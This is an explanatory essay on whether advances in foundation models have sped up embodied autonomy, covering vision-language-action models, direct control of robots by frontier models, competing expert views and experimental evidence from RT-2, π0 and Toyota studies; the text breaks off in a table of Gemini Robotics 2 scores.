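# Has progress in foundation models transferred to embodied autonomy?

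## What it would mean for progress to transfer

Embodied autonomy is the ability of a machine to sense its surroundings, decide what to do and act in the physical world without a person controlling it. A driverless taxi that slows for a cyclist and steers round them has this ability. A welding arm in a car factory mostly lacks it, however precise it is, because engineers have arranged the factory so that the same joint appears in the same place thousands of times. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) distinguishes autonomy from automation by active decision-making. An autonomous robot, unlike an automated one, cannot rely on its designers to have removed surprises from its workspace.

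*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines a foundation model as a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many different tasks, and gives the text model GPT-3 as an example. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose language and image models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026. These models have improved very quickly in language, code and images. Robots and self-driving cars have improved too, but people in both fields disagree about how much of that improvement foundation models caused.

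### The models inside a robot

A policy is the program or network that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. A thermostat has a simple one that reads the temperature and switches the boiler on or off. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a robot's policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). Here oₜ is what the robot observes at time t, which includes its camera images, an instruction in words and the state of its joints. Aₜ is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the policy computes the next chunk.

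Many recent robot policies start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. A VLM can, for example, read the label on a photographed milk carton and say whether the milk is out of date. Developers turn a VLM into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training it further on robot data until it outputs movements, so that a kitchen robot can respond to "put the red cup in the sink" by moving its arm. RT-2, the first VLA, wrote robot movements as text tokens, so it could generate them the same way it generated words. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes from its definition of a VLA any system whose language model only chooses among ready-made skills.

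A world action model (WAM) is a policy built on a model that predicts future video. It predicts what the cameras will show and outputs the movement that should bring it about. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes WAMs from VLAs, which output only the movement, and from plain world models, which predict what would follow from an action but do not choose one. According to Kadam and Parsa, VLAs start with better language and reasoning, while WAMs start with a better grasp of how objects move.

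### Acting and answering

A model that is good at answering questions is not necessarily good at acting, because actions change the physical world. If a robot drops a plate, the plate is broken and the pieces appear in the robot's next camera image. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of simulated legged robots and found that even tiny mistakes could topple a robot unless the model corrected them at once. They paused the simulator while each model computed its next command, since otherwise many tests would have failed on slowness alone. A real robot's surroundings do not pause while it computes. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a flying drone replans its path about 10 times a second and adjusts its flight about 200 times a second. Training data is also harder to get. The internet is full of text but has no comparable record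 of joint angles and grip forces, and ordinary video does not specify the actions behind what it shows. Robot companies therefore pay people to steer robots remotely (teleoperation) and record the results. π0, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, a little over a year of continuous recording.

These difficulties affect some machines more than others. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They give this as the main reason that moving around is commercially far ahead of handling objects. It is also a reason to judge cars and robot arms separately.

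### Four routes from foundation models to machines

Loading a dishwasher is a useful test case because several companies have tried it and it is harder than it sounds. According to *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a post by the humanoid robot maker Figure, the robot has to separate plates from a messy stack, turn a glass over or pass it from hand to hand, and set each item into a rack with only centimetres of room for error. Progress in foundation models could transfer to such a robot in four ways.

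The robot can inherit pretrained weights, the numbers that a network has already learned. Its makers take a VLM that can tell a wine glass from a mug and train it further on recordings of people steering the robot through the job. The recordings then need to cover grip and placement, but not what a glass looks like. ameliakmichael, writing on Substack in August 2026, notes that Figure's model Helix uses an open-weight VLM with 7 billion parameters and that π0 uses one with 3 billion. Both are small next to frontier models, and *VIA* (2026) describes VLAs as often orders of magnitude smaller than the frontier because computing power and robot data are limited. A carmaker can do the same, for instance to help a car recognise a police officer's hand signals.

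A company can instead copy the training recipe and leave the language model out. The recipe is to gather a very large and varied dataset, pretrain one network on all of it, fine-tune that network on the job at hand, and then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. For the dishwasher, the company would pool recordings of many robots doing many chores, add some hours of dish loading, and then reward the robot for each rack it fills without breaking anything. Rivière and Denain list as examples Skild AI, which pretrains on simulations of many robot bodies, and Generalist AI, which pretrains on real robot recordings. Part of Figure's newer system also follows the recipe without using any words. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a 10-million-parameter network that handles balance and coordination. Figure trained it in simulation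 on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, and the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Direct control uses no separate robot policy. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) defines it as a setting in which a frontier model generates numerical commands from an instruction, camera images and the interaction history. For example, given the instruction "load the dishwasher" and a picture of the sink, the model writes out, as text, the position to which the gripper should move. The robot moves, the model receives a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the rack is full. The harness is the software that supplies the pictures and tools and carries out the commands. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, ran GPT-6 Astra this way on a benchmark of memory tasks for which it had no specific training, and it succeeded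 in 92.1% of 800 episodes. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) also covers a "harness with policy", in which the frontier model would decide which dish comes next and call a trained robot policy to move it.

A frontier model can also speed up the engineers who build a dishwasher-loading robot, though the robot itself might contain no language model. Coding agents could write the software that processes the camera images, label the recordings, build a simulated kitchen and run training experiments overnight. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes Google's model building simulated copies of real scenes from a robot's camera feed. *SimEX* (2026), a project with Amazon researchers, applies coding agents to robotics research in simulation.

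Real systems mix these routes. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a frontier model controls a robot directly, given five successful demonstrations, and the recordings of its attempts become training data for a smaller local policy. The routes are still worth distinguishing because a better frontier model affects the robot differently through each. Under direct control, the robot can improve on the day the new model is released. Borrowed weights help only once the makers rebuild their policy on a newer VLM, and only if the old VLM was limiting the robot. ameliakmichael thinks it usually is not, since a small VLM already identifies the objects on a table well enough. A copied recipe gains nothing from a new model as such. Faster engineering would appear gradually across the work of many teams and would be the easiest to miss.

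### What "measurably sped up" requires

Showing that foundation models have measurably sped up progress in embodied autonomy requires a fixed task, a way to score it, and an estimate of how the score would have changed without those models.

Holding the task constant is hard. "Loading the dishwasher" can mean a few large plates in a familiar kitchen or everything in a stranger's sink. When Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence in February 2026, Figure's robot could load glasses, bowls and plates but not forks and knives, and Figure had not shown it working in a new kitchen. Kadam and Parsa report that two VLAs that scored above 90% on a standard simulated test scored zero when testers moved the objects only slightly.

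The most obvious measure of transfer is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. Companies often leave it out. Figure showed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, through 61 consecutive actions, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the footage took. A second measure is the time and cost of teaching a new task. A robot can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. One roboticist set a list of household challenges, including key insertion and peanut butter spreading, and Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat it within months. Physical Intelligence needed only a little task-specific data, under nine hours, for most of its attempts at the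 list. But by Rivière and Denain's account, its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average, which is too low for a commercial product.

A third measure is how much the machines are deployed, which is the hardest to stage for a video. Dyna Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and companies can count the miles their cars drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Deployment also depends on prices, regulators and customers, so it can lag well behind what the machines can do.

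The next step is to compare the pace of progress with what it would have been without foundation models. Suppose robots first manage nine dishwashers in ten, in kitchens new to them, in year T, and that without these models they would have done so in year T₀. The speed-up is T₀ − T, but only T can be observed.

Researchers can make the missing comparison themselves on a small scale. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked both to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use the company's model Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team needed about half the time on the tasks that both teams finished. This is a real counterfactual for the engineering route, but it covers only two teams on a single day. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team that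 lost it may have struggled more than people who had never relied on it. In *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy later gave the job to a newer Claude model working without human help. The model still could not bring the ball back, but it took only 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without.

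Researchers can run a different controlled test of borrowed weights and copied recipes by comparing robots trained with and without broad pretraining. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with specialists trained for single tasks, over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, and the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. A result like this shows that pretraining helps, but not how many years foundation models have moved robotics forward, because without them the same engineers would have spent their time and money on something else, perhaps something good.

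The field as a whole has no control group, and its training data, market and hardware all changed at the same time. Training sets for robot policies went from about 130,000 recorded episodes for RT-1, a forerunner of RT-2, to "tens of thousands of hours" for a recent Physical Intelligence model. Rivière and Denain put the warehouse robotics market at $10–15 billion, growing by 15–20% a year. Between Figure's first dishwasher demonstration and Helix 02, the company added cameras in the palms, fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, the 1,000 hours of human motion and the new balance network. Its published account doesn't show how much each contributed. Kadam and Parsa find the same problem across the research literature, where new designs usually come with new data and new training schedules. Of the 43 works on handling objects in their survey, only 16 give a single count of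 the robot episodes used.

It also makes sense to exclude the effects of funding from transfer. If excitement about chatbots led investors to fund robot companies, and the companies spent the money on teleoperators, then foundation models did speed up robotics in a sense. But no model, method or tool passed from one field to the other, and the same money raised for any other reason would have had the same effect. A rise in robot performance since the chatbot boom began is therefore weak evidence of transfer by itself, because funding could have caused it.

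The release dates of frontier models can help separate the effect of new models from the steadier growth of data and funding. Labs do not time their releases to suit robotics, so a jump in robot performance straight after one would suggest that the new model caused it. In August 2026 ameliakmichael saw no dramatic effect of new releases on robotics. The direct-control results came later, in October, from a general model that the researchers had not trained on the robot tasks. With direct control, swapping in a newer model can change the score immediately, at least on a benchmark.

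## Three answers and where they part

People who build robots interpret the same results differently. Some think a better general model is now automatically a better robot controller. Others think robotics advances mostly on its own, so a new language model changes little. A third group thinks better models leave the main obstacles in place: robots lack data about physical contact, must react quickly, and must be shown to be safe. Jim Fan, who leads a robotics research group at NVIDIA, holds a fourth view, that robotics should copy the method behind language models but start from video instead of language.

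### A better model as a better robot controller

In *VIA*, researchers at Stanford University had ordinary coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, control a robot arm directly. The agent sees the scene with a virtual gripper drawn on top. It moves the virtual gripper, looks at the new picture and adjusts until the position seems right, and then the real arm moves there.

1. Handling objects takes perception, physical reasoning, planning and control. Frontier models have already learned a lot of perception and reasoning from internet data.
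2. Agents built on these models can also act step by step. They operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking, checking the result and correcting their mistakes.
3. A robot can be one more program for the agent to operate, if the interface lets the agent check a movement before the robot makes it.
4. Turning a model into a VLA gives up some of this ability. VLAs are much smaller than frontier models, and training on robot movements can damage a model's reasoning and its understanding of images.
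5. The frontier model should therefore control the robot itself. Any improvement in the model then improves the robot, and nobody has to collect robot data.

The main evidence is a comparison of models on the same simulated robot, interface and six tasks. The success rate rose from 38% with the smallest of three OpenAI models to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Each model made only ten attempts per task, but a rise that large is not luck. Because only the model differed, the comparison comes close to the control group that the field as a whole lacks.

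People who favour using frontier models directly disagree about what the model should produce. In some systems it writes a program that runs the robot. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presents this "agentic robotics" as a rising theme of the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, and describes the code as interpretable. The Stanford researchers object that the program then does the seeing and acting instead of the model. The robot often can do no better than the functions people wrote for it, such as one that finds a green cube in an image.

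It is doubtful that the results on these tasks extend to robot work in general. In the VIA tests, objects mostly stayed where they were until the robot moved them, and the researchers say their system is too slow to catch a ball. They allowed an hour for most simulated attempts and two for the longest task, although successful runs usually took far less. They argue that many valuable jobs do not need speed, and that existing robots do not do those jobs reliably either. They also suggest using a slow frontier model to train a small, fast policy, as *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* does. That policy would still need robot data, but a model would produce it instead of a person.

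### Why a new release might not help

ameliakmichael made the case for a weak link in an essay that also appeared, on 17 August, as FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026). FAI is a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation.

1. In policies built on a VLM, the VLM interprets the instruction and the scene, and components made specially for robots handle the detailed movement.
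2. Small, freely available VLMs already do their part well enough.
3. Once the robot can tell which object is the mug, a better VLM does not give it a better grip.
4. Robotics companies otherwise improve their policies by training on more of their own data. What they take from language models is mostly general lessons, such as the value of more pretraining data.
5. A new frontier model therefore rarely leads to a better robot.

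When she wrote, the evidence supported her view. Even coding agents, though useful in neighbouring fields, had not greatly sped up robotics. She knew of only a few exceptions, including Waddle Labs, a start-up that wants agents such as Claude Code to control robots by writing code or by calling smaller VLAs.

She wrote that the link might strengthen if frontier models passed some threshold of capability. They might control robots themselves or change how companies train them, for instance by simulating friction accurately or working out robot actions from existing video. Robotics could then improve suddenly, and a forecast based on the slow growth of robot data would miss it. But she was unsure that this would happen. Robots may need data that only slow, tedious teleoperation can supply, or companies might reach human-level robots just by scaling up today's VLAs before frontier models come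 to matter.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026), 17 days after FAI published the essay, and strong direct-control results followed within weeks. These results undercut her conclusion that new releases rarely help, at least for slow tasks on a table or in a single room, where the threshold she imagined seems to have been reached. They do not contradict her premises about VLMs, because direct control does not put a small VLM inside a robot policy.

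The software around the model may explain part of the change. In the VIA tests, models older than Astra did much better with the virtual gripper than without it, while Astra did nearly as well without it. The older models may have had some of the ability before anyone built a good way to use it.

The essay doesn't say how high its threshold is, so it fits almost any result and is hard to refute as a whole. Its narrower claims are easier to test. One is that a better VLM does little to improve a VLA. Another is that humanoids are much harder for frontier models to control than robots with simple interfaces, because staying upright takes hundreds to thousands of joint commands per second. The autumn's results with robot arms don't test the claim about humanoids.

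### Data, reaction time and safety

Two veteran roboticists, Rodney Brooks and Ken Goldberg, published their arguments within weeks of each other in 2025, a year before Astra. One of Brooks's earlier companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current one makes wheeled warehouse robots. Goldberg teaches at Berkeley and co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. The arguments differ but together support the following case.

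1. A network can learn a skill only from data that contain what the skill depends on.
2. Skilled handling depends on touch, force and friction, and the internet has almost no record of these.
3. Every known substitute has a flaw. Teleoperation is slow, simulators get the contact between objects wrong, and software cannot recover exact hand movements from video.
4. A working robot must also react in time, and near people it must be safe even when it fails.
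5. Better general models supply none of this, so data collection, engineering and safety approval set the pace.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that engineers shaped the signal to suit the task before machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods that go back to telephone engineering. Image systems arrange pixels in a grid and look for the same patterns everywhere in it, an idea that came from research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as word fragments. People already knew how to record sound, pictures and writing and send them over long distances. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch, so it is not known what input to give the network.

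Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University to show how much touch matters. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In 2025 Figure and Tesla were betting that video of people at work would be enough, but video doesn't capture what those receptors sense. Figure has since moved somewhat closer to Brooks's position by using fingertip sensors in Helix 02.

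Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. A standard policy responds only to what the robot senses at that moment, whereas people, he suggests, more often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Direct control partly addresses this objection, since the agents in VIA planned the order of their moves before touching any block, but their plans did not use touch.

Brooks's critics can also use the comparison with language. He accepts that language models became fluent without the experience of the world that researchers had expected them to need, and robots could likewise become dexterous without the sense of touch he thinks they need. One reader of the essay pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands. He sets the standard that high because he is arguing against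 companies that promise humanoids able to take over any manual job without changes to the job. His argument is compatible with the results of the VIA robot, which folded towels and pulled a lamp chain with a simple gripper, guided by cameras and a laser scanner.

Brooks's safety argument does not depend on learning. Today's humanoids stay upright by pumping energy into their legs whenever they start to tip, and if one falls anyway, that energy goes into swinging metal limbs. A better controller would make falls rarer but no less dangerous. A robot s times as tall has about s³ times the mass and, by his reckoning, needs s³ times the energy to balance, so a full-size humanoid needs eight times as much as a half-size one. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks, and he expects that nobody will certify such robots for shared spaces until someone designs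 a safer way of walking.

Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, he wrote that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. His blog had no newer post by 20 October, so he had not responded there to the direct-control results.

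Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, is less pessimistic. He accepts that general models trained on data will eventually beat hand-engineered systems, and asks only when this will happen. The 100,000 years in the title is his estimate of how long it would take, at 2025 rates, to collect as much robot data as a large VLM's training set holds. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk. But when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water.

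Goldberg therefore wants companies to put robots to work on narrow jobs now, by combining learned components with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". By this he means separate modules, based on geometry and physics, that engineers can test and repair one at a time. The robots record data while they work, which helps them learn similar jobs. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years this way. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but he also has more experience with it than most people.

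Goldberg's estimate assumes that robots must learn from robot data, and in roughly the quantity that VLMs need. Direct control puts that assumption in doubt, because the model learned about objects without any robot recordings from the tasks at hand. But it also fits his advice fairly well. In VIA, the frontier model decides where the gripper should go, and a simple, long-established type of controller moves the arm there. Goldberg has worked on such combinations, and he and Fan both co-authored CaP-X, a 2026 framework for testing and improving agents that write robot code. Goldberg does not appear to have responded publicly to the autumn's results.

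In the autumn of 2026, there was little disagreement that slow reaction time limited foundation models in embodied tasks. The Stanford researchers concede this, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes frontier reasoning systems as good planners that latency and size still hold back in practice. People disagree about whether the limitation will last.

The public also has little evidence for judging robots. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that anyone can try ChatGPT, while robots appear mostly in test facilities and demo videos.

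### Video instead of language

Fan calls the resemblance between robotics and language models "the great parallel", according to RAISE Summit's *Robotics* (2026), the abstract of a keynote he gave in Paris in July. Daft, a software company, reported an earlier version of the talk on its blog, and the investment firm Foundamental relays his comparison with apes in its post *Where are we with robotics foundation models?* (2026). Together, these sources give the following steps in his argument.

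1. Language models followed the recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, beginning with the prediction of the next word. The latest stage is to automate the research itself.
2. Robots can follow the same path if they begin by learning to predict what the physical world will do next.
3. Language is a poor starting point, because physical skill does not come from it. Apes have almost no language, yet they know what happens when they tip something over.
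4. A VLA puts language first and action last, since the part that produces movement is only a small addition to the VLM.
5. Robotics should therefore replace VLAs with WAMs, and teleoperation with video from cameras that people wear while they work.

Fan expects robots to pass a "physical Turing test" within two to three years, meaning that people could not tell whether a person or a machine did a physical job.

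NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains why video might help. A VLM can interpret "push down the lever", but only scarce robot data can teach it which movement that requires. A video model trained with text descriptions has already learned what pushing a lever looks like, and a movement is often easier to work out from a picture of its result than from words. Varied video should also stop a policy from memorising a small robot dataset. The post presents these ideas as hypotheses that still lack clean, matched comparisons.

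Its author also ran a small experiment with Google's video model Veo 3.1. Given one picture of a robot arm beside a toaster, the model had to generate a video of the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth and the steps came in the right order, but the lever did not go all the way down, and the robot's gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. The video got the general look of the scene right, but a controller also needs the particular robot to be right.

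FLUX 3 Action gives Fan some newer support. Black Forest Labs derived it from a model pretrained largely on video, and in September it set a record on a simulated robot benchmark with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. But the benchmark compares whole systems, so the result cannot show how much of the gain came from pretraining on video.

Brooks's and Goldberg's objections apply fully to Fan, since video shows neither how hard a hand grips nor exactly where a finger is. GPT-6 Astra's control of the Stanford robot is also hard to reconcile with his claim that language is the wrong base. Fan could reply that a model so large and slow will never run most robots. NVIDIA itself has not settled on one approach. In November it promoted both WAMs and coding agents, and the author of its post on WAMs expects a hybrid of VLA and WAM to win.

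### The questions that divide them

Several of these people could be right at once about different machines and jobs. A frontier model might be the best controller for a slow assembly task while touch data still limits a robot nurse. The disagreements that evidence could settle come down to these questions:

- Does a VLA improve when its makers put a much stronger VLM inside it and change nothing else?
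- With the same robot data, does a policy pretrained on video beat one pretrained on images and text?
- Can an unmodified frontier model do jobs that depend on force and feel, such as pushing in a tight plug?
- Can frontier models become fast enough to control moving machines, or train small policies that are?
- Do robots need less new data for each task as general models improve?
- Did foundation models make driverless cars work, or did years of driving data and engineering?
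- Do better models shorten the time it takes to show that a machine is safe among people?

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A better general model is a better robot controller | Newer frontier models stop improving results on a fixed set of real tasks, or improve them only where speed and force do not matter |
| New releases do little for robots | Robot makers repeatedly see large gains within weeks of a frontier release, on the same robots and tasks as before |
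| Data, reaction time and safety set the pace | A robot with no touch sensing and no new robot data matches a skilled worker at a job full of delicate contact, and soon wins approval to work beside people |
| Video is the right base and language the wrong one | In matched tests with the same robot data, policies that start from a VLM do as well as policies that start from a video model |

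## What pretrained weights add to a robot

Experiments since 2023 show fairly clearly that what a VLM learns about objects and language carries over to a robot built on it. The evidence is more mixed on whether pretrained weights also make a robot better at moving.

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Suppose a one-armed robot receives the instruction "put the red cup in the sink". A typical VLA turns this into movement as follows.

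1. An image encoder cuts each camera picture into small square patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers, called a vector. Patches that show similar things get similar vectors.
2. A tokenizer splits the instruction into word fragments, and each fragment also gets a vector.
3. The backbone, which is a pretrained language model, processes all these vectors together. In each layer every vector takes in information from the others, so the vectors for "red cup" come to draw on the patches where the cup is.
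4. An output stage turns the result into an action chunk.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

The borrowed weights are in the image encoder and the backbone. VLAs differ most in the output stage.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, wrote each robot command as text with eight parts: one for whether to stop, six for how far to move and rotate the gripper, and one for how far to open it. The engineers divided the range of each continuous value into 256 equal bins and gave each bin its own token. If a value had a range of 20 centimetres, each bin would be just under a millimetre wide. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, worked the same way and was trained on about 970,000 recorded robot episodes.

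Writing movements one token at a time becomes awkward when they are long and detailed. A chunk of 50 time steps for two arms, with seven values per arm at each step, would need 700 tokens. A later method called FAST compresses the chunk first, much as an image format compresses a photograph. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora et al., Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) reports that FAST needs about 42 tokens per chunk on the Toyota Research Institute's robot data.

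π0 does without tokens for movement and uses flow matching. The network starts from random numbers, one for each value in the chunk, and shifts them in a few steps until they form a sensible movement. To train it, engineers take a recorded chunk Aₜ, draw random noise ε of the same size, pick a number τ between 0 and 1, and mix the chunk with the noise:

Aₜ(τ) = τAₜ + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network v receives the observation oₜ, the mixture and τ, and training adjusts its weights to make this loss small on average:

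L = ‖ v(oₜ, Aₜ(τ), τ) − (Aₜ − ε) ‖²

Aₜ − ε is the direction that leads straight from the noise to the recorded movement, so the network learns which way to go from any point along the route. For example, if a chunk has a single value, the recorded movement is 2 centimetres, the noise is −1 and τ is 0.25, then the mixture is −0.25 and the correct direction is 3. Going from −0.25 at a rate of 3 for the remaining three quarters of the route ends at 2, the recorded movement. When the robot is working, there is no recording to aim for, so π0 starts from noise and takes ten steps, each time computing a direction and following it for a tenth of the route.

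Flow matching works well when there is more than one good movement. If half the people in the recordings reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, a network trained to give one best guess would average the two and hit the vase. With flow matching, some random starting points produce a reach to the left and others a reach to the right.

Developers can also keep training the backbone on words while the output stage learns to move, which they call co-training. Lin and colleagues use the combined loss

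L = M₁L₁ + wM₂L₂

L₁ is the flow-matching loss, and L₂ is the loss for predicting the next token. The weight w sets how much L₂ counts. M₁ and M₂ switch the two losses on or off for each example, so a captioned photograph trains the model only through L₂. Without some form of this combined training, training on robot recordings can overwrite what the VLM learned in pretraining.

### What RT-2 got from the web

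Google DeepMind tested RT-2 in about 6,000 attempts on real robots and compared it with RT-1, which was trained on the same robot recordings but not built on a VLM. On tasks from the recordings, the two versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time, compared with 92% for RT-1. With objects, backgrounds and rooms that were new to the robot, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1.

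The researchers also tested RT-2 and RT-1 on instructions that their robot training data did not cover, such as moving an object to a printed number or to a picture of a particular celebrity. RT-2 succeeded about three times as often as RT-1.

RT-1 was also a far smaller network with a different design, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of the pretrained weights. The researchers came closer by training the 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 from scratch on robot data. Its average success rate under new conditions was 9%, against 42% for the same network with the pretrained weights.

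RT-2 states that the robot learned no new motions from the web data. When someone asked for the extinct animal, the robot could pick out the toy dinosaur, but it picked up the toy with a grasp it had practised on other objects.

### New homes and new tasks

In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, the successor to π0, in three homes that were not in its training data. The network first writes the next small step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movement for it. The robots put dishes in sinks, made beds and cleared clothes off floors, often completing several steps in a row, though they made mistakes. In mock homes, π0.5 performed almost as well as a version trained on data from the test home.

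π0.5 learned most of its household behavior from other robot data. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in roughly 100 homes, and leaving out either these varied locations or the recordings from other kinds of robot made the model noticeably worse. The web data mattered most when an instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot data. This fits the RT-2 results, because a VLM should be good at naming unfamiliar objects.

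The model that Barreiros and colleagues pretrained at the Toyota Research Institute in 2025 outperformed single-task specialists after fine-tuning. This supports copying the foundation-model recipe rather than borrowing language weights, because the model was pretrained on about 1,700 hours of robot data and used a much smaller pretrained encoder for images and text instead of a VLM backbone. The evidence is unusually strong because the comparison included a large number of attempts, with blind and randomised testing on the real robots. But before fine-tuning, the pretrained model did not reliably beat the specialists, and the researchers suspected that its small language encoder made it hard to steer with instructions.

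The 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, also from Toyota, put a real VLM in that place. All their policies used the same 3-billion-parameter VLM and 523 hours of recordings from the target robot. To this they added different kinds of extra training data, alone and in combination:

- photographs with questions and answers about objects and positions
- written descriptions of the robot recordings
- 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots
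- 2,271 hours of video filmed by people as they worked
- movements compressed into tokens, as in FAST

The study compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts and tested the differences for statistical significance, which is rare in this field.

None of the extra data made a statistically significant difference on tasks the policy had already practised. The images with text, the written descriptions and the other robots' recordings all helped with new tasks, altered lighting and textures, and unfamiliar wording. The policy that combined all the useful kinds of data succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at unseen simulated tasks. The reported improvement over the policy without extra data is 36.4%, but it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, so that policy scored either about 36% or about 53%. The gain is large in both cases. In the real-world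 test of following instructions, the combined policy completed 69.4% of the work on average.

The "unseen" simulated tasks were new, but the objects and surroundings were the same as in training, and several tasks mainly tested understanding, such as picking out the red food or telling fruit from vegetables. The pattern from RT-2, no gain on practised tasks and a large gain on new ones, appeared again three years later in another laboratory with a much smaller VLM.

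Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned policies on three long, fiddly tasks, using 200 demonstrations for each: packing items into a string bag, pouring ingredients into soup and putting clean dishes away. The policy with all the extra data completed 90.2% of the work on average, well ahead of one pretrained only on the target robot's recordings and further ahead of one with no pretraining. The weaker policies mostly failed on precision, such as lining up a cap with a bottle, gripping a spatula correctly or handling a transparent cup, so the result does not fit a neat division between understanding and movement.

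The best policy had also trained on recordings from other robots, so its extra precision may have come from those rather than from web knowledge. Poor vision could also explain some of these failures, since a transparent cup is hard to locate in a picture.

The study also bears on Jim Fan's case for video. Converting the human videos into text descriptions improved generalisation, whereas converting them into compressed movement codes helped only when the policy had little robot data to learn from. This is some evidence against the idea that language is the wrong base, but it does not test a WAM, because none of these policies learned to predict future video.

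FAST tokens did not help either, and worsened results on unseen tasks. Physical Intelligence, which has larger robot datasets, has reported benefits from training with them. Lin and colleagues think the tokens might start to help with more data.

### Putting in a better language model

Lin and colleagues conclude that progress towards general robot policies is "intrinsically linked" to advances in foundation models. Their experiments can't establish this, because every policy started from the same VLM. A test would need to change the VLM and keep everything else the same.

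RT-2 gives some evidence that a bigger VLM makes a better robot. Its average success under new conditions rose from 44% to 63% when the VLM grew from 5 billion to 55 billion parameters. But OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, beat RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2, by 16.5 percentage points over 29 tasks. OpenVLA had more robot data and a different image encoder, so the comparison shows only that a bigger VLM does not guarantee a better robot.

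*VLM4VLA*, a preprint from January 2026, is the most direct test of the question. It turned a range of VLMs into VLAs by adding the same small set of new weights to each, then tested them on three simulated benchmarks. Starting from pretrained weights was consistently better than starting from scratch, but a VLM's scores on general tests were a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performed. Further training on skills that sound useful for a robot, such as pointing at objects or judging depth, did not reliably help. The image encoder, rather than the language model, held the policies back.

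This supports ameliakmichael's claim that a better VLM does little for a VLA, at least for the small VLMs that robot makers use. It also suggests that the RT-2 result differed because RT-2's tests relied heavily on recognising new things. The small VLMs of 2023 were worse at that than today's, so a larger model had more to add. Neither study used a backbone as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Gemini Robotics, task by task

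Google DeepMind builds its VLAs on its own Gemini models and reports separate scores for different tasks, so its results help show how well a robot performs when it is built on a strong VLM. Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, can control a whole humanoid, while earlier versions controlled only the upper body. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists scores from the company's charts.

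| Robot | Task | Score with version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
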